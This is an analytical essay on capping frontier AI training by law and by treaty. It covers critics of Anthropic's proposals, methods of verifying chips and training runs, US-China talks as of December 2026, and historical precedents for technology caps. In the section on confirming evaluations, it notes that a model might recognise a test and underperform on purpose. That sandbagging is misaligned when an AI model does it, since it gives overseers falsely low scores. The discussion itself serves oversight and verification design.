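David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that few people outside the AI-safety movement have the expertise to audit a frontier developer, and that many people within the movement have ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's associates might therefore end up supervising its competitors.

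The best answer to critics is to design the system so that nobody has to trust Anthropic. The company's own framework suggests barring evaluators who have a financial interest in a developer, paying evaluators from a common fund, assigning them at random and eventually having a government agency do the evaluations. These measures would help, but they wouldn't quickly create more experts. Hill says bank supervisors have missed major failures despite all their powers, and have often been accused of being too close to the banks. Critics also have reason to watch how the law is drafted. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, yet Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, revealed in October, would have overridden state laws.

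Even honest regulation can favour large companies, because they can more easily afford to comply. Hot Air quotes a complaint that Anthropic's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is only 1% of the compute needed to train today's frontier models, so it would cover much smaller developers. The June framework's revenue and spending test mostly addresses this complaint, if the final law keeps it.

A ceiling raises a different problem for competition. If it applies only to new models, as MIRI's draft treaty mostly does, companies that already own stronger ones keep products that nobody else may legally build. If it also restricts existing models, the leaders lose the most. A regulator worried about entrenching the leaders should therefore prefer to restrict existing models too, or let newcomers build models as capable as those it leaves in use.

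Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. The events of June make this a strong objection. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient.

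But officials exercised that discretion without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one doesn't remove it. A statute could require them to apply published standards equally and let companies appeal quickly to a court. Anthropic also suggests that the agency should act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant risk by the developer or an independent evaluator, and not on its own assessment of risk. That is too restrictive for enforcing a ceiling, because the agency couldn't act if both the developer and the evaluator were wrong. A published limit would restrain officials better, though someone would still have to adjust it as algorithms improved. The statute would also have to restrict the use of export controls for the same purpose, or officials could easily bypass the new safeguards.

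### The administration and Congress

The Trump administration has opposed formal regulation while exercising a good deal of control over individual models. Trump argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Sriram Krishnan, who was the White House's senior AI adviser until June, said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Sacks calls Hassabis's body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts that models would wait in a queue. The administration prefers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, according to Amodei, supports steps similar to embedded evaluators.

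In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further still, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress to pass three narrower bills aimed at keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Those bills would not give a regulator power over American training runs.

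The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027. Any of these bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

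## How could states check that others keep to the ceiling?

A ceiling that binds developers in only one country gives developers elsewhere time to catch up and then move ahead. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would cap training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere.

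80,000 Hours and Tom's Hardware give similar estimates, of about six months now and perhaps nine later. These figures measure how long followers take to match a result someone else has already achieved. Chinese developers might take longer to go further, since they would have no stronger American model to learn from and they have worse chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not a neutral judge, thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So an American ceiling might hold back the world's best models for more than six months, but probably not long enough to finish the missing safety research.

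Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments would need to check on each other, though the United States might manage without an agreement for a while if export controls kept its lead large and very strong security prevented theft of its models. They assume a cheating state would be willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want checks that make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They divide the work into three tasks: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that reported evaluations are genuine.

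### Finding the chips

The simplest method is to count AI chips. Each government declares which data centres hold them and keeps a register of their owners, and foreign inspectors check a random sample. Suppose a site has declared 100,000 chips but 1,000 are missing. Inspectors who check 300 of the declared chips at random have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to 26%.

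The operator could also return missing chips just before a visit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and guarded perimeters. They think governments could set up a register in under a year.

Chips sold before the register began are the weak point, because millions exist and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. If a country with two million H100s hid 2% of them before the first count, those 40,000 chips, running at half speed, could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten months. New chips are much easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

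Inspectors could look for secret data centres instead, using intelligence sources or records of electricity use. But there are tens of thousands of data centres in the world, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart think this search may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, so the search might miss the 40,000 in the example.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

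In a location check, the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer from the approved location while the chip is elsewhere. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a capable state with physical access to them. They estimate that better-protected chips are at least two years away, and that replacing most of the chips in use would then take more than another year.

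It might be faster to add a small security processor to existing chips, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Developing this could take one to two years, and producing and fitting it another year. Inspectors would still have to find the chips first, and each government would have to trust that the other hadn't built in a secret way to extract the keys.

### Checking what known chips are doing

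In "compute accounting", a data centre logs every job its chips run. Inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

Checking compliance gets harder as the ceiling gets lower. In 100 days, 100,000 H100 chips running at half speed perform about 4.3×10<sup>26</sup> operations. If inspectors can account for 99% of that, the remaining 1% is more than four times MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. To rule out a violation, they would have to account for about 99.8%. Under Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the same data centre could not exceed the limit in 100 days, whatever it ran.

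Inspectors can verify the log by repeating some of the jobs and comparing results. Since the jobs contain trade secrets and perhaps military ones, inspectors would need to repeat them in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Measuring the chips' power use from outside is less intrusive, but a state could disguise a training run as ordinary use.

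They find limits on the connections between chips more promising. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections and a very slow connection to the outside. Groups that train a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters, and these updates are far larger than the text a group sends to users. If a group produces 100,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, it sends 0.4 megabytes per second, so a connection of one megabyte per second is enough to serve users. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full update at two bytes per parameter would take more than two days to send over that connection, and training needs many thousands of updates.

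Engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. But a cheater could compress the updates or train a model on a single group of chips. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six months. They would reach the draft treaty's limit for further training of existing models, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, in 18 days. The method therefore works much better for a high ceiling on pretraining than for a low one.

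The security processor described earlier could also save snapshots of a chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years.

Very small sites would be exempt from these checks, but a cheater could spread a training run over many of them, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart focused on large pretraining runs partly because these are easier to verify, and they acknowledge that governments may later have to control post-training and everyday use. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to police because it takes less compute and consists largely of generating text, as ordinary use does.

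### Confirming that evaluations are genuine

A limit on measured capability requires a different check. If one government reports that a model showed no dangerous abilities in tests, the other needs to know that the tested model is the one in use. The first government won't hand over the model, and the second may not want to reveal its test questions.

Both could use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs only approved code and keeps its data unreadable even to the machine's owner. The model and the questions go in, and only the score comes out. The processor can also calculate a fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if any parameter changes. If this fingerprint matches that of the model in use, the tested model and the model in use have the same parameters.

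Nvidia's chips already support a version of this. Scher and Thiergart expect basic systems soon but suspect that current chips couldn't withstand an attack by a powerful state. A developer would also have to repeat the tests after any further training, because training changes the fingerprint.

The fingerprint can't reveal a model that the government never declared, so inspectors would still have to find and monitor the chips. It also can't show whether the tests were any good. If the model recognised the test and underperformed, the other government would receive an authentic score that was too low. Scher and Thiergart likewise think the science of evaluation may be too immature, even if engineers solve the security problems.

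They believe states could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed to very soon, provided they admitted inspectors. They also say most of the techniques need years of development. Physical access can often replace the missing technology, so an early agreement would depend heavily on governments accepting foreign inspectors in their most sensitive data centres.

### MIRI's treaty and two alternatives

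Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The council would stay small so that it could act quickly, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The treaty would support each country's own intelligence-gathering, so that no country would have to rely on a joint body's findings.

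The members' police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Clusters larger than 16 H100s would have to be kept in monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuous access to the chips there, mainly to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips would allow fewer inspections.

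States that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out could lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

These threats could work against a small country, but they are much less credible if the violator is the United States or China, because the other would have to confront a nuclear power and the council couldn't function without both. The main deterrent between those two would be the expectation that if one resumed development, the other would too. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information, and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it, so they also describe a version introduced in stages.

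Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a less restrictive treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers could continue above a compute threshold under strict oversight from a network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the developers' security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would impose a ceiling only if the institutes used that power, and an institute might be reluctant to use it against its own country's leading company. But governments could start with audits they already know how to do, before they agreed on a level where everyone must stop.

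In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI, Haydn Belfield, who studies AI governance, proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor each country's domestic rules. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", states without rules certified by the agency could not import advanced chips. He also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together.

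Belfield's plan gives most countries a clear reason to join, because they can't make such chips themselves, but it gives China less reason. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may buy, as China tries to build its own supply. China might also see a joint American and allied project as a plan to win the AI race. MIRI's design handles this better by making China a co-owner of the system, but it can't start until the US and China agree.

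### Would rivals cheat?

A common argument against an international ceiling is that a rival would sign it and then secretly build more powerful AI. Scher and Thiergart take the incentive to cheat seriously, because the country that builds the AI gets most of the benefit while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. If governments think that risk is fairly low, each may decide to race, even if all of them would be better off stopping together.

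Suppose a successful secret project is worth *G* to a government, getting caught costs it *L*, and inspectors catch the project with probability *p*. Cheating pays on average if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need a better than 50% chance of catching it to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need a better than 90% chance. Weak penalties therefore require very good inspections, and penalties and inspections may both fail to deter a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power.

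But a secret project has to be large to change that balance. With 1,000 hidden H100s, a country could break MIRI's limit in 23 days but would need about 32 years to match Grok 4's training run with the same methods. The violations that inspectors are most likely to miss are also the least dangerous, as long as the ceiling leaves a wide margin. Better algorithms, which a cheater could also develop in secret, would shrink that margin.

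Supporters of a ceiling also argue that a government that feared losing control of superintelligence would have good reason not to build it secretly. This argument is strong for MIRI's treaty if both governments share the fear, but much weaker for a ceiling meant to keep models incapable of cyberattacks. A spy agency could get a lot of use from a model that finds unknown software flaws, and such a model would endanger its owner much less than a superintelligence would. So governments would be most tempted to cheat on the low ceiling that inability arguments in cybersecurity now require.

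Even a government that wanted to comply might start a secret project if it couldn't tell what its rival was doing. Inspections would reduce this danger by warning it of cheating in time to respond. An agreement with imperfect inspections would still be better than none, since a rival that would cheat under a treaty would presumably race openly without one, and could move faster.

### Models that anyone can download

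Governments can't recall a published model that exceeds the ceiling, but they can stop large cloud companies from hosting it and monitor attempts to train it further on large clusters. Small groups could still run it. The 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

States would have little time to act. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, so a four-month lag would bring an open-weight equivalent around the start of January 2027. This is a rough estimate, because the lag describes overall ability and could be longer or shorter for cyberattacks. But MIRI expected a treaty to take one to two years to come into force,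 so a government that waits until a closed model demonstrates a dangerous ability has probably waited too long to negotiate limits on publishing open-weight models with the same ability.

If governments froze the frontier, open-weight models would catch up within months at that rate, and control arguments would fail for downloaded copies. So unless the ceiling is low enough for an inability argument to work, the agreement needs a separate, lower ceiling for models with published weights, and China would have to accept it too.

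### US-China talks as of December 2026

The US and China agreed in May to resume talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations in New York, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both sides agreed to hold another round in November and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, while China's State Council called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

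The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche considers a case in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. The two sides still have to agree on what counts as an incident. A Chinese state-media account expected the November round to discuss that definition, deadlines for reporting and consequences for failing to report, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

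The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave 27 November as the date for that round in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in December, and Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them at the November summit in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced it on television, but neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they also haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Outside observers can't easily tell whether a person approved a strike, so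 this promise may be even harder to verify than a limit on training.

None of these commitments limits what developers may build. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help them trust each other's evaluations, but it falls far short of letting inspectors into data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in remarks reported by The Straits Times.

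Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese experts have also rejected the American companies' calls to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", though he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These concerns overlap with Amodei's worry about AI that builds its own successors, and they may be the most realistic place to start negotiating a shared limit.

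A dispute over chips is making the talks harder. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The restrictions may preserve the lead that would let the United States slow down alone for a while. They also give China another reason to build chips outside any system that American inspectors could monitor. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

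## What happened when law capped other dangerous technologies?

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, but governments have been capping other dangerous technologies for about a century. Some of those limits held for years, while others failed because designers found ways around them or because ordinary products came to exceed them.

### Battleships

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build bigger battleships. The treaty (printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) banned new battleships above 35,000 tons or with guns wider than 16 inches. It also capped the total tonnage each country could build as replacements. The United States and Britain could each build 525,000 tons, enough for 15 ships of the maximum size. Japan could build enough for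 nine, and France and Italy enough for five each.

The negotiators set the limits near the largest ships already afloat, rather than working out how big a battleship had to be before it became dangerous. The heaviest American ship on the treaty's list was 32,600 tons and the heaviest Japanese one was 33,800, and both had 16-inch guns. The treaty let Britain keep *Hood*, which was over the limit at 41,200 tons. MIRI also used existing models to choose its compute cap, though it aimed below the leading ones.

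The treaty also covered existing ships. Navies had six months to disable the ships they gave up and 18 months to destroy them. They could add up to 3,000 tons to a ship they kept, to protect it from aircraft and submarines, but most navies couldn't give it bigger guns or thicker side armour.

Governments had to tell each other the size of every new ship, but nobody had the right to inspect one, and some governments lied. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar, where the British found that it was well over its 10,000-ton limit.

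Designers also found legal ways around the rules. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because Britain had recently built some nearly that large and wanted to keep them. The maximum soon became the standard size, and navies began competing over cruisers instead of battleships. Japan designed a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay under 10,000 tons, since the treaty didn't count carriers below that size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed this gap. It also barred small carriers from having guns above 6.1 inches, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

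Aircraft did more than any of this to make the limits obsolete. The treaty capped the size of carriers but not the performance of their planes. By the 1940s, those planes could sink a battleship while their carrier stayed far beyond the range of the battleship's guns.

The signatories had agreed to meet after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments", and any of them could end the treaty at the end of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. Japan resented its smaller allowance and gave notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. Still, the treaty had held back battleship building for well over a decade.

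### Underground nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, describes the talks in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). Soviet weapons officials first wanted a quota for each size of test, including one or two tests above a megaton. The Americans wouldn't discuss it, and the Soviet delegation saw that such a complex scheme would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

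A former American official later told Timerbaev how the leaders chose the limit. The US military wanted 600 kilotons. Henry Kissinger thought that too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, then had President Nixon propose 150 at the summit. Leonid Brezhnev stepped out with two colleagues, then returned and accepted. The account is second-hand, but Timerbaev thinks it fairly reliable. By then both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads, so the limit did little to constrain them.

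They spent much longer arguing about how to measure a test. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield *Y* from the magnitude *m* of the tremor it causes:

*m* = *a* + *b* × log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

The value of *a* depends on the local rock. Hard rock at the Soviet test site in Semipalatinsk produced a stronger signal than the rock in Nevada for the same yield. If *b* is 0.75 and the hard rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst using the Nevada formula would mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 377 kilotons.

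The negotiators had foreseen some of this, and the treaty required each side to share geological data and the yields of past explosions for calibration. But the two sides didn't have to exchange the data until they ratified the treaty, which took 16 years. By 1985 the United States had queried 13 Soviet tests and the Soviet Union eight American ones. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of violating the limit. Timerbaev thinks geology explains many of the queries.

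In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure an explosion at its test site. A new method tracked the shock wave close to the blast and gave a more accurate yield. The scientist who led the Soviet side said the American test was 180 kilotons, above the limit. If he is right, even experienced designers could overshoot a limit by 20% while demonstrating how to comply with it. The two governments agreed on new inspection rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both had said since 1976 that they would observe it.

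The treaty's limit on test yields didn't stop either country from developing large weapons, because designers could test a big warhead at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield. Both countries stopped testing altogether soon after the treaty took effect, so the limit then had little practical effect.

The treaty also had a dual-use problem, because the Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civilian work such as digging canals and storing gas. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* (1976) acknowledges that there is "no essential distinction" between a civilian device and a weapon. The two governments therefore made a second treaty that applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual civilian explosions. Explosions were classified by location, so any that took place outside a weapons test site counted as civilian and the rest counted as weapons tests.

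### Computer exports

US limits on computer exports are the closest precedent for a compute cap. Officials counted millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell faster machines to certain countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how the limit rose:

| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
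| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, 2,000 for military ones |
| 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit roughly doubled every year for a decade. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that required a licence in 1992.

Officials raised the speed at which computer exports needed a licence because faster machines had become common, even though a machine of a given speed could still be used for the same dangerous work. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. Exporting that computer would have required a licence in 1992 but not in 1994. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) complained that nobody had stated which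 military uses each level was supposed to prevent.

Officials also raised the limit based on forecasts. They justified the 2002 increase partly by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be widely available. GAO found that only one of ten companies surveyed had such a system, IT World Canada reported. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate, but the increases went ahead.

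Buyers could also get around the limit by linking cheaper machines together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) calls the system "ineffective" because people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, when the limit was 28,000. GAO had earlier suggested requiring manufacturers to modify exported computers so that buyers couldn't upgrade them past the limit, but it found that the government had never examined that option.

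Some buyers broke the rules. Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers without a licence and moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. American officials were supposed to check how buyers in countries such as China used the machines, but by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 visits.

The United States replaced MTOPS in 2006 with a measure better suited to modern machines, but manufacturers could still design products to stay under a numerical limit. In 2022 the government restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded set levels of both computing speed and connection speed. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, an existing chip modified to have slower connections, and the government rewrote the rule in 2023.

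### Encryption exports

The United States also limited exports of encryption by the length of the key, the string of bits that unlocks a message. Key length is easy to check, and its effect on a brute-force attack is easy to calculate because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys per second would need about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, 2.3 years to try every 56-bit key and about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try every 128-bit key.

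The usual limit on encryption keys in exported commercial products was 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In 1996 the government allowed 56-bit keys if the manufacturer promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover them, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. From January 2000, companies could sell products with keys of any length to most customers abroad after a technical review.

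The export controls on encryption failed largely because strong encryption was available abroad anyway. Foreign companies sold it, and Americans could publish the code. Supporters of the program PGP printed its source code in a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls on source code violated the right to free speech, though other courts disagreed. A developer barred from publishing a model's parameters might try the same argument, but parameters are much harder to interpret as human expression than source code is.

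### Enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations mostly use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs use about 90%. The 2015 nuclear agreement barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium above 3.67%, a level sufficient for power stations.

That limit wasn't enough on its own, because enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. Iran therefore also had to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years and keep its stockpile below 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, according to Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell*. At the maximum enrichment, that much gas contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg that the International Atomic Energy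 Agency (IAEA) assumes a bomb needs.

The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. They could calculate limits from that aim because physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs and how fast centrifuges enrich it.

Inspectors could measure enrichment directly from samples. The IAEA also monitored the production of centrifuge parts, and was to monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, according to the Luxembourg Forum. Until 2019, the IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. But the agreement let Iran build more advanced centrifuges from about the eighth year, which the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, said would give it a "surge capacity" once the early restrictions ended.

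Most of the restrictions on Iran's nuclear program had fixed end dates. According to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*, one stage of sanctions relief would come after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

The agreement broke down for political reasons before most of those dates arrived. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium beyond the 3.67% limit the following year. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. By the same calculation as before, enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the work needed to reach 90%.

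Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks, but in November 2026 they still couldn't verify where that stockpile was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had also never let them into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

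### Virus research and Asilomar

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause followed accidents at government laboratories and a dispute over experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. It covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air among mammals.

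This limit had no numerical threshold. Officials had to predict from a grant proposal what an experiment would produce, much as an AI regulator would have to forecast a model's abilities before training. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten. The pause didn't apply to privately funded researchers.

NIH did set a numerical limit in 2016, when it let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance continue its coronavirus research with a laboratory in Wuhan on condition that work stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report a result promptly, as required. EcoHealth said it had disclosed the data in 2018. NIH had relied on EcoHealth to report when it reached the limit.

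The government commissioned a study of risks and benefits and took advice from an expert board before lifting the pause in December 2017. It replaced the pause with case-by-case review of the riskiest projects. Disagreement continued over which research was too dangerous, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause.

Biologists set an earlier example of relaxing limits in stages. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold, including growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

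In 1976, NIH turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, with four levels of laboratory containment. Researchers then tested one of the fears by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax the rules at the end of the 1970s and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

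Asilomar's rules put some experiments on hold, but otherwise they worked more like capability thresholds than a ceiling, because scientists could do riskier work if they had better containment. Scientists could also test a feared organism in a sealed laboratory with good reason to think the seal would hold, an advantage that AI developers lack.

### What the cases have in common

| Limit | Basis for the number | How governments checked | Main ways around it | How it ended |
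|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships: 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Existing ships | Reports by each government | Large cruisers, small carriers, false figures | Japan gave notice, which ended it in 1936 |
| Nuclear tests: 150 kilotons | A bargain between leaders | Seismic signals, later on-site measurement | Testing large warheads at reduced yield | Overtaken by an end to testing |
| Computer exports: at first 195 MTOPS | Speed of available machines | Licences and some visits | Clusters, illegal sales | Raised almost a thousandfold, then a new measure |
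| Encryption exports: 40 bits | Weak enough to break | Licences and technical review | Foreign products, printed code | Any key length allowed after review |
| Iran's uranium: 3.67% | Fuel for power stations | Continuous monitoring and inspections | Better centrifuges | US withdrew in 2018, and Iran exceeded it in 2019 |
| Virus research: expected harmfulness or spread | No general number | Review of grants | Exceptions, private funding | Replaced by case-by-case review |

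A numerical limit is useful only while the number tracks the danger. Uranium enrichment kept tracking it because the physics of a bomb didn't change. Computer speed stopped tracking it when people learned to link machines, and battleship tonnage mattered less once aircraft could sink the ships. A compute cap is more like the limits on computer speed and tonnage, since better algorithms change what a given amount of compute can do.

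Governments should also agree on how to measure something before they limit it. The nuclear powers argued over yields for more than a decade, and the naval powers had no way to check each other's figures. Iran's agreement had detailed monitoring from the start, and the main limits held until the political bargain collapsed.

Designers build right up to a limit or just outside its definition, as they did with 10,000-ton cruisers and the A800 chip. A regulator should expect AI developers to do the same and should be able to change the definition quickly. The naval powers took eight years to close the loophole for small aircraft carriers, while the US government took one year to rewrite its chip rule.

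Limits tend to weaken when they bind only some of the people who can do the work. American companies complained that they couldn't sell encryption that foreign competitors could, and this helped persuade the government to relax its restrictions. Similarly, restrictions on federal research funding did not apply to private or foreign work. A national cap on AI would face similar pressure.

The caps also differed in whether they depended on an agreed date or an agreed condition. Most of Iran's restrictions were due to end on fixed dates whether or not the danger had passed, and any naval power could end the 1922 treaty from the end of 1936 by giving notice. The biologists at Asilomar expected to revise their rules as they learned more, and the government studied the risks before it lifted the virus pause. But the computer controls show that requiring reasons does little if nobody can reject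 bad ones.

### Where AI differs

Limits on ships, bombs and uranium are poor guides to controlling finished AI models, because software is much easier to copy. Encryption is a better guide, and that precedent is discouraging. Ease of copying matters much less for limits on training, since a developer needs a large and expensive set of chips to build a frontier model. A ceiling is therefore more likely to work by preventing a model from being built than by containing it afterwards.

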